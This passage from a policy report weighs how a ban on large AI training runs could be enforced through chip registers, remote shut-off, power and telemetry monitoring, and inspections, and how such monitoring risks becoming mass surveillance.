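MIRI's 120-day deadline covers moving the chips as well as listing them. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger centre and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers do now. If the American government took property to do this, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation.

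Inspectors at these sites would need to distinguish permitted uses of the chips from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry written answers, but it would be far too slow for the constant exchange of data needed to train one large model across many groups. They think minor changes to existing equipment would make this possible.

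Software can also recognise training from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy for one set of classifiers, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. MIRI's crude but effective fallback is to keep chips switched off wherever inspectors can't verify their use.

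### Switching chips off remotely

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would eventually equip the chips with cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, and would use simpler kill switches until that software is ready. This would support the deterrent that *Plan A* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". MIRI's agreement would give its Executive Council a similar power, for use when the Council can't verify compliance.

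One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops unless it receives a new licence with a valid cryptographic signature. The authority can therefore stop a chip by withholding the next licence, without having to send a stop signal. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design puts one supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A single processor is easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat the design.

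Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips would have the mechanism. But Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in a year or two, provided inspectors already knew where the chips were. Governments could share control of the switch so that none could use it alone.

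### What export controls have achieved

American export controls are the best available test of chip control, and many chips have got past them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, which is twice the share that Plan A's forecasters expect to go untraced.

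Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It added up the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of known dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, and the two estimates overlapped considerably. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips, and possibly as few as 10,000, were smuggled in 2024 alone.

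In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Nvidia did carry out some checks of its own, including an inspection triggered by the size of one broker's $120 million order, but Epoch AI still counts that order among its smuggling cases.

If one developer had all 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. The American developer xAI had about that much computing power at the end of 2025. But dealers sold many of the smuggled chips in small lots, and scattered chips are less useful. The controls have also hurt Chinese laboratories. Chan testified that they lack the computing power of their American competitors and have had to compensate with engineering. That engineering also makes enforcement harder, because it produces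 more efficient methods that reduce the number of chips anyone needs.

Smuggling is a more serious problem for a Western project that excludes China than for a joint ban. Selling smuggled American chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise. If China were a partner in enforcement, it could close that market, although a government that wanted to cheat could still quietly protect its own suppliers. A Western project would still have to stop the chips at the border.

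Controls on the chips themselves also do not cover customers who rent them. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies that are not on a sanctions list are generally allowed to use chips in other countries through the cloud. Washington can still reach many of those chips, because American companies operate a large share of the world's data centres. Weijers, Veld and Baker found that American companies ran 48 per cent, by investment value, of the projects in a dataset of 775 outside the United States.

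Policy changes have also weakened the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework to regulate access to AI computing power worldwide, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) called the most comprehensive American attempt to do so. The Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but lifted the restriction in July. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, JD Supra reported.

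The January 2026 rule put that decision into effect. It replaced a presumption that the government would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review, and it let China receive up to half as much computing power from each product as American customers had received. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said China's government was rejecting the H200. A ban meant to prevent extinction would have to last much longer than these policies did, and governments would have to resist trading it away.

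### How legitimate chip control would be

There is a strong case that chip control is necessary. If enforcers can't count chips, they have to look for forbidden training by watching researchers and searching premises, which is far more intrusive. A voluntary register would be less coercive, but Scher and colleagues doubt it would reassure anyone, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

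It is also proportionate, at least at first. Alexander expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent and to move the industry from around the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for how irritating it is to work in. Phones and laptops would be exempt unless their production was on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments might then cap output or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. A limit of 16 chips affects few individuals now, but if algorithms keep improving, enforcers will have to lower it, and it will then affect many more people.

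The United States has solid legal authority over its chip exports, which Congress put under the Commerce Department's control in 2018. A compulsory register of chips inside the country would probably need a new law, and inspections abroad would need a treaty. Accountability is weaker, because the same law let the department issue the January rule without asking for public comment, and a foreign company denied chips has no vote in the country that denied them.

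Existing controls openly fail the test of equal application, because one purpose of the January rule is to keep China's computing power below America's. MIRI's limits would bind the United States and China as well as other countries, though only those two would start with seats on the Council that enforces them. An exclusive project would be further from equality, since it would collect the chips it denied to everyone else.

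Most of these measures are reversible, as Washington's frequent policy changes have shown. Shut-off circuits are harder to undo, because they would remain in the chips after the agreement that justified them had ended. Hospitals, banks and armed forces in a country with no chip industry could then depend on hardware that stopped working whenever Washington or Beijing declined to renew a licence. Chip control would require inspecting few companies, but it would give the states that control the supply chain this power over all the others.

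## Finding small, hidden and distributed training runs

A chip register covers only the chips that owners declare or investigators trace. Someone may be training a forbidden model on unregistered chips, or on declared chips while claiming to run something harmless. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses two terms from arms control for these problems: completeness, which means that enforcers have accounted for every chip that could train a model, and correctness, which means that owners use their declared chips as they say they do. Enforcers have to search a whole country to check completeness, but they can check correctness by watching buildings they already know about.

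### Why large data centres are hard to hide

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a big data centre needs a lot of power and cooling. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt in practice, and Parshall adds 60 per cent for cooling. Finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, even using a less precise number format that doubles their speed. With cooling, they would draw 32 megawatts around the clock, as much as 26,000 American homes, and the site would cover at least 5,000 square metres. Satellites can easily find sites above about 10 megawatts, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect their heat.

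An owner could try to hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the extra load would be noticeable if it exceeded a fifth of the factory's own load. Under that assumption, only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide 32 megawatts, and they belong to heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

Ten megawatts is enough for about 6,000 H100s, which fits Scher and colleagues' estimate of what intelligence services could find.

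### How one run can spread over many sites

In conventional training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate adjustments to the model's weights, and share them before starting the next batch. Large runs repeat this cycle about once a second. Developers therefore prefer to put all the chips in one building, connected by links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

Distributed training needs much less communication. In a method called DiLoCo, which researchers introduced in 2023, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. They exchange so little data that home broadband could in theory be enough, as Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

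Developers already spread training over several sites for commercial reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that companies have trained several frontier models by combining data centres. It also estimates that startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million.

The largest published DiLoCo-type run produced Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72.7 billion weights. Its developers used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Rahman, and matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. This is reassuring for an exclusive project protected by a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which is about 2,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is only about twice what the Covenant run used.

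### What a distributed run would cost

Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested whether a well-funded developer could evade the institute's own draft agreement. In the model, the developer keeps every site within the equivalent of sixteen H100s, so that none has to be registered, connects the sites by home broadband, and trains for up to two years. The model then discounts the computation twice:

- local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η
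- quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The factor η (eta) is the share of the computation that remains useful when the developer spreads it across sites. Letting the sites train separately between updates wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the computation, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 per cent. The largest loss usually comes from averaging the updates from many sites whose copies of the model have diverged, which can waste 10 to 85 per cent. Splitting one copy of the model between sites causes a further loss. The factor χ (chi) accounts for the limited memory of a small site, which restricts the size of the model. Training a small model for too long achieves less than using the same computation to train a larger one.

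| Local-equivalent compute | Sites | η | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
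| 10^26 FLOP (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

η rises again in the last two rows because the model assumes a different way of dividing the work when there are thousands of sites.

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using a site large enough to register, and can produce models as capable as the current frontier. The table supports the first claim for thresholds up to 10^26, but not for MacAskill's limit of 10^27. The second claim looks weaker. A developer who spent $2.3 billion to match GPT-5's training compute would get a model that a single data centre could have produced with less than a third of that compute. Rahman thinks this measure undervalues moderately overtrained models, because companies deliberately overtrain theirs to make them cheaper to run. But the models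 in the last two rows are far more than moderately overtrained, by factors of 31 and 51.

The figures at the top of the table are also more reliable than those at the bottom. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Two sites are well within the range of those experiments.

A ban would give evaders more time to train by slowing everyone else's progress. When AI is advancing quickly, it makes no sense to train for too long, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months.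 Rahman assumes that MIRI's agreement would cut growth to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which gives T = 1/(0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years. A longer hidden run would also give informants and inspectors more time to find it.

Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help, since the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than a household's. Chip tracking is more promising. So are rewards for informants, because an evader needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at every site. Rahman also recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. To train a model of the same quality, an evader would then need about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

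### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall examined whether the American electricity grid could reveal the same small sites. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty homes, so an ordinary house is an unlikely place to hide them. That leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters. About 943,000 commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most businesses use much less at night, while a training site's load stays steady. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. An operator who simply rented a building and plugged in the chips would therefore be easy to spot. Switching the chips off for half the day would look more normal but double the number needed.

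Utilities may be able to do this without reading each customer's meter, because they generally have instruments on the roughly 200,000 lines that leave local substations and can compare the total on a line with what its known customers use. Parshall had no public data from those instruments, so the precision estimates come partly from meters on the Caltech campus.

British Columbia offers a precedent for finding hidden sites through their electricity use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings across about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. It could detect the theft because stolen power left a gap between what it supplied and what it billed, but chips hidden behind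 a factory's meter leave no such gap if the factory pays its bill.

Parshall accepts that grid data cannot directly reveal these "cloaked" sites, and calculates how many premises inspectors would have to visit instead. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide sixteen chips under the one-fifth rule, and fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048. If k of N possible hosts have hidden chips and inspectors visit n hosts at random, the chance that they miss every hidden site is about (1 − n/N)^k. With 131 hidden sites among 235,000 hosts, about 5,300 visits over two years reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

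| Size of the hidden run | Sites of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

With any of these figures, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. In the worst case, evaders can put small clusters inside much larger hosts. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

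Random inspection enforces high limits much better than low ones, because bigger runs need more sites and are therefore easier to catch. In Rahman's model, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two sites. By the same formula, inspectors would have to enter about 91,000 premises a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and inspections on that scale would also harm liberty. Random inspection could plausibly enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP in the United States, but not MIRI's lower limit.

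Even the more encouraging numbers hold only if inspectors who enter the right building always find the chips. If they missed half of the hidden clusters they visited, they would need twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that nobody has falsified the grid data and leaves out operators who generate their own electricity off the grid.

The chance of detection needed to deter a developer depends on what the developer hopes to gain. Under the rule Parshall uses, a rational developer cheats if the chance of getting caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain is nine times the penalty, enforcers need a better than 90 per cent chance of catching the developer, and if it is 99 times the penalty, they need a better than 99 per cent chance. A government that expects AGI to decide its country's future could accept a very high chance of getting caught.

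### Recognising training in a known data centre

At a declared site, the main difficulty is distinguishing training from permitted inference. When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured false alarms in power-based detection. Researchers have since begun to measure them and to test classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for signs of training in a building's electricity use. Chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange updates, so a large training run makes power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. Inference has no such pattern because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing. In practice, the timing of the training pattern drifts as chips slow down or overheat. Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method from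 sonar and gravitational-wave research that finds the most likely path of a drifting signal.

Tests of the method used simulated five-minute recordings of power use. In each simulated data centre, either one training run or an inference workload accounted for 90 per cent of peak AI power, and smaller jobs made up the rest. When the operator hid nothing, the method caught at least 96 per cent of the training runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Inspectors could clamp one onto a supply cable and would not have to trust the operator's hardware or staff.

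With a 1 per cent error rate on each five-minute reading, an honest data centre would set off almost three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before they accused anyone. Operators can also try to disguise the beat. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, the most effective of which hid training in up to 73 per cent of readings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs, with false alarms for only one honest run in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

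These results are promising but not yet reliable enough to support accusing a government of breaking a treaty. The readings come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and other jobs with a similar rhythm also trigger the alarm.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine measurements every second, including temperature, power and memory use. Nvidia's chips already provide these readings, which contain no information about the model's weights or training data. Of the jobs, 867 were training, nearly half of them disguised. The others included inference, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. A classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the harmless samples.

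The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Its accuracy against kinds of disguise absent from its training data averaged about 95 per cent, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader had studied the inner workings of the previous version. Defenders have an advantage partly because training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Training also requires calculating how to correct the model's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as producing its output.

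The largest machines in the experiment had only eight chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of thousands. They also depend on nobody altering the chips' readings, which the owner of a data centre could do, though a cloud customer can't. Rahman and Tajdari say that enforcers would need tamper-resistant chips, a secure channel for the readings and protected monitoring software. The clamp-on meter avoids the need to trust the chips' readings, but has so far worked only in simulation.

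Chip readings are therefore most useful at first in rented data centres. A developer might divide a run among several cloud companies so that no company sees a job above the limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist think enforcers could probably detect this. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detection depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own chips.

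### How better algorithms lower the threshold

All these methods rely on detecting a certain amount of computation, and a given model needs less of it as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Sixteen H100s could do that in a week, and the run would fall below even MIRI's lower monitoring threshold.

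The threefold estimate comes from a study of language models that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. Rahman and Parshall both still used it in 2026 as the current rate of progress. For a world under MIRI's agreement, which would ban much algorithm research, Rahman assumes a gain of 50 per cent a year. That figure draws on correspondence with the people who drafted the agreement, and nobody can measure it. The table adds a hypothetical tenfold rate, in case AI systems accelerate the research.

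| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after five years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (assumed under MIRI's agreement) | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| Threefold (2024 estimate) | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 week |
| Tenfold (hypothetical) | 10^19 FLOP | 26 minutes |

At the threefold rate, a run of this scale soon needs only one small site, so distributed training stops mattering. Inspections also become less useful. Parshall's inspectors have two years to find a hidden site, but a run that takes a week could be over before the month's electricity readings came in. Inspectors could still find the chips after that, but the model could already have been moved elsewhere.

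Enforcers could lower the registration limit every year, but it would soon cover consumer equipment. Sixteen H100s now take five years to train a model at MIRI's limit. For the largest unregistered cluster to take just as long five years from now, at the threefold rate, the registration limit would have to fall to about a fifteenth of an H100, which many gaming computers would exceed.

Plan A would hold back progress in algorithms and let AI improve mainly by adding chips. Companies publish their research under that plan, so a hidden project would quickly get any better method, but it would not get the extra chips in monitored data centres. An exclusive project could keep its methods secret, but every theft or leak would reduce the computing power a rival needed, and the enforcers might not know it had happened.

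### Secret state projects and consumer devices

A government can hide more than a company can, because it may control the electricity company, the customs service and the police who would receive an informant's report. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but not against states.

Plan A estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power (80 per cent interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the plan competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000. The scenario assumes a world total of around 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them in use for AI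 research.

A covert project with 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months, which would exceed every fixed limit in these plans. Plan A's forecasters can tolerate this because the legal developers would have about 200 times as much computing power for research and should stay well ahead. The same argument could apply to an exclusive project that kept expanding, but not to MIRI's coalition, which would have stopped its own development and could be overtaken by a hidden project. A large lead also doesn't help if the covert project can reach a dangerous level of ability without overtaking the leader.

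In a post published the day after the scenario, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained. The record of export controls suggests that the estimate could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, already exceeds what the covert project has in that branch. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. However, China would help with enforcement under Plan A, which it did not do for export controls. Scattered or rented chips are also hard to combine into one secret project.

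Consumer devices are a more distant problem. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Small chips have too little memory and communicate too slowly to be as useful for training as their combined speed suggests. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, and cannot imagine it doing so secretly.

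The paper does raise a concern about growth in the computing power of consumer devices, which will double by the mid-2030s at current rates and could double sooner if AGI drives an economic boom. Better algorithms might matter more. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, then after five years training a model as capable as today's frontier models would take only about one device in every 2,500 to 5,000. Plan A's restraint on algorithms would slow that decline, but an exclusive project would do so only if its enforcers also controlled research elsewhere.

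### How long watching large sites could protect a monopoly

Enforcers with accurate grid data can today find large data centres and most small ones whose operators take no precautions against detection. They cannot reliably find a few small clusters that draw power through other customers' meters, or a cluster that a government hides with the help of its own electricity company.

An exclusive project that monitored only sites above 10 megawatts would miss a building just below that line, which could hold about 6,000 H100s. At the rate used for the earlier calculations, those chips would perform around 8 × 10^25 operations in a year, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-5. Monitoring large sites alone therefore could not enforce a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 operations, even now.

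A limit of 10^27 would hold for longer, because the same building would currently need about 13 years to reach it. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then after a little over two years the building would need only one year to train an equally capable model. At Rahman's slower rate, that point would come after about six years.

A rival could avoid the wait by connecting several buildings. By Parshall's figures, ten to twelve sites with 2,048 chips each could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, and each site would draw only 3.3 megawatts. At the 2025 price, the chips for twelve sites would cost about $770 million. Nobody has published a DiLoCo run near that size, but frontier companies already train across several data centres, so an exclusive project shouldn't assume that distributed training will be too difficult for its rivals.

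Monitoring only large sites might therefore protect a monopoly for two or three years against a rival with one hidden building, and perhaps not at all against a determined rival with a billion dollars. Beyond that, the monopoly would depend on knowing where nearly all the chips are and on stopping better algorithms from spreading.

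## When the search for training runs becomes surveillance of everyone

Chip registers and power meters at data centres collect information about equipment, and most people would never notice them. But as forbidden training needs less hardware, enforcers have to look inside more buildings, and eventually at what people do on their own computers. Critics fear what they call turnkey totalitarianism, in which officials build a system of surveillance and control for a limited purpose and a later ruler turns it against all citizens at once.

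### Church, Binney and Snowden

In 1975 Senator Frank Church led an investigation that exposed how American intelligence agencies had opened citizens' mail and collected their telegrams. In a television interview that August, Church said that the country needed to monitor foreign communications, but that the government could turn the same technology on Americans at any time and leave them "no place to hide". He warned that if a dictator ever took over, the government could discover even the most careful attempt to organise resistance.

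William Binney, a mathematician who helped design the surveillance systems of the National Security Agency (NSA) and resigned in 2001, told *Wired* in 2012 that the United States was very close to "a turnkey totalitarian state". A year later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had given classified documents to journalists, warned of "turnkey tyranny". Snowden said that only policy restrained the agency, and that a new leader could cite a new threat and "find the switch".

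All three feared that a government would spend years building the capacity to watch people for one purpose, such as catching spies, and that only rules would then stop officials from using it for others. If cameras are already installed in people's homes and the law says to leave them off, a would-be dictator can change the law in a day or ignore it, instead of spending years installing cameras. The people who built the system may have had good intentions, but they no longer control it.

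How much a dictator would gain depends on what the system collects. A list of chip serial numbers would be little help in finding dissidents. Records of household electricity use, internet traffic or conversations with AI would be much more useful.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for considering such a system anyway comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It runs as follows:

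1. Inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed so far, but the urn may contain a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back.
2. Humanity has been lucky. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, cities would have been destroyed by people with all sorts of motives.
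3. States today can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
4. Under those conditions, some level of technology may make devastation extremely likely. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
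5. Narrower remedies have gaps. Scientists rediscover secrets, the ingredients may be everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.
6. General protection therefore requires preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone who begins preparing mass destruction, and global governance that can control states.

Bostrom illustrates such policing with an imagined "freedom tag" that everyone has to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI that classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the recording and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and people and AI check the officers for abuse. If the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

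A system like this would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. Designers might reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. Building the system carefully in advance might also prevent a worse one from being rushed into place during a crisis.

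Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He sets aside most objections to surveillance as already well known, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. His argument also supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. Training a large AI model is not such an act, because millions of people want better models and an exclusive project would be training them itself.

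"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" mentions the race to superintelligence only briefly, as an example of powerful actors with bad incentives. Its remedy for that problem is cooperation between states, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could make such conflicts worse. The argument for freedom tags, the surveillance devices everyone would wear, would apply to AI only if small groups could build a catastrophic system from widely available equipment. As long as frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, the hypothesis supports controls on companies and governments rather than on everyone.

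### Caplan's fear of a tyranny without rivals

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats permanent world dictatorship as a global catastrophe in itself, and one that attempts to prevent other catastrophes could cause. Past totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Caplan noted on the blog Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

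A world government might not mellow or collapse in the same way. Writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin cites Caplan's article and points out that a worldwide totalitarian regime would have no foreign rival to overthrow it and no freer country for its subjects to compare it with.

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In his chapter, the estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. Caplan admits these are guesses, but they show how much his estimate of the risk depends on countries staying independent.

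*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that several unlikely things would have to happen before such a regime could exist. It would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. A worldwide ban on AGI development wouldn't give anyone that much power. But it would put inspectors in many countries and might give a small group the ability to shut off the world's AI chips, which would make domination and entrenchment easier. The danger is greater with an exclusive project than with joint enforcement by the United States and China, which leaves at least two governments able to resist each other.

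Caplan and Bostrom could both be right. Their disagreement matters most if governments can't be trusted to keep surveillance within its original limits, and the United States has published a good deal of evidence on that question.

### Telephone records under Section 215

In 1998 Congress allowed the government to obtain business records for foreign intelligence investigations. The records could come from transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and the government needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that this could include records of nearly every telephone call in the country. The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls,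 but not what people said.

Snowden's leaks made the programme public in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, then investigated. *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, reports that the board unanimously found that the programme had not proved useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots. The board also warned that bulk call records can reveal highly sensitive personal information. According to the law firm Hunton, the board concluded that the programme exceeded what the statute allowed.

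Congress banned bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with narrower access to call records. The NSA stopped using that power in August 2019 and deleted the records it had obtained, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The power expired in March 2020. For most newer investigations, the business records law again covers only the four kinds of company it covered in 1998.

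Even narrow orders can reach many people. In 2025 the court issued three business records orders, aimed at three targets. The orders produced 268,369 telephone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers. The count is so high because it includes the identifiers of everyone who was in contact with a target.

The history of Section 215 supports the turnkey warning in one respect. Officials turned a power to investigate terrorism into a record of almost everyone's calls with only a secret court's agreement, and without a dictator in power. But the rules worked once people outside the system knew what it was doing. An employee broke the law to leak the program seven years after the court agreed to it, and Congress reversed the expansion within two years of the leak.

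### Searches of Americans' data under Section 702

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approved the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. When an American exchanged messages with a target, the agencies obtained the American's messages too. Officials could then search the collection for an American's name, telephone number or email address.

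| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms about Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about Americans at three other agencies | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The other agencies are the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center. The FBI's reporting years begin in December. Its figures are imperfect because a name counts once no matter how often the FBI searches for it, and a batch of fifty searches counts as fifty about Americans even if only one is.

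Some of the earlier searches had little to do with foreign spies. A court opinion declassified in 2023 described FBI searches for 133 people arrested in connection with the 2020 protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau tightened its procedures, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law. FBI staff must now justify each search about an American in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits each one within 180 days. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* counts 119,383 search terms in 2022, so the total fell by 94 per cent in three years.

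The same 2024 law also added the international drug trade to the purposes for which agencies may collect messages. In February 2025 the court rejected the government's first application to use this power, and in April it approved a revised one. The law extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It exempts homes, hotels and restaurants, but its wording is broad enough to cover data centre operators, which an AGI enforcer would most want to monitor.

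FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025. This probably isn't purpose creep, because ODNI says all the 2025 searches were made to meet the government's duty to disclose evidence in legal cases. In all three years, the FBI reported no criminal investigations of Americans that were unrelated to national security and began with Section 702 data.

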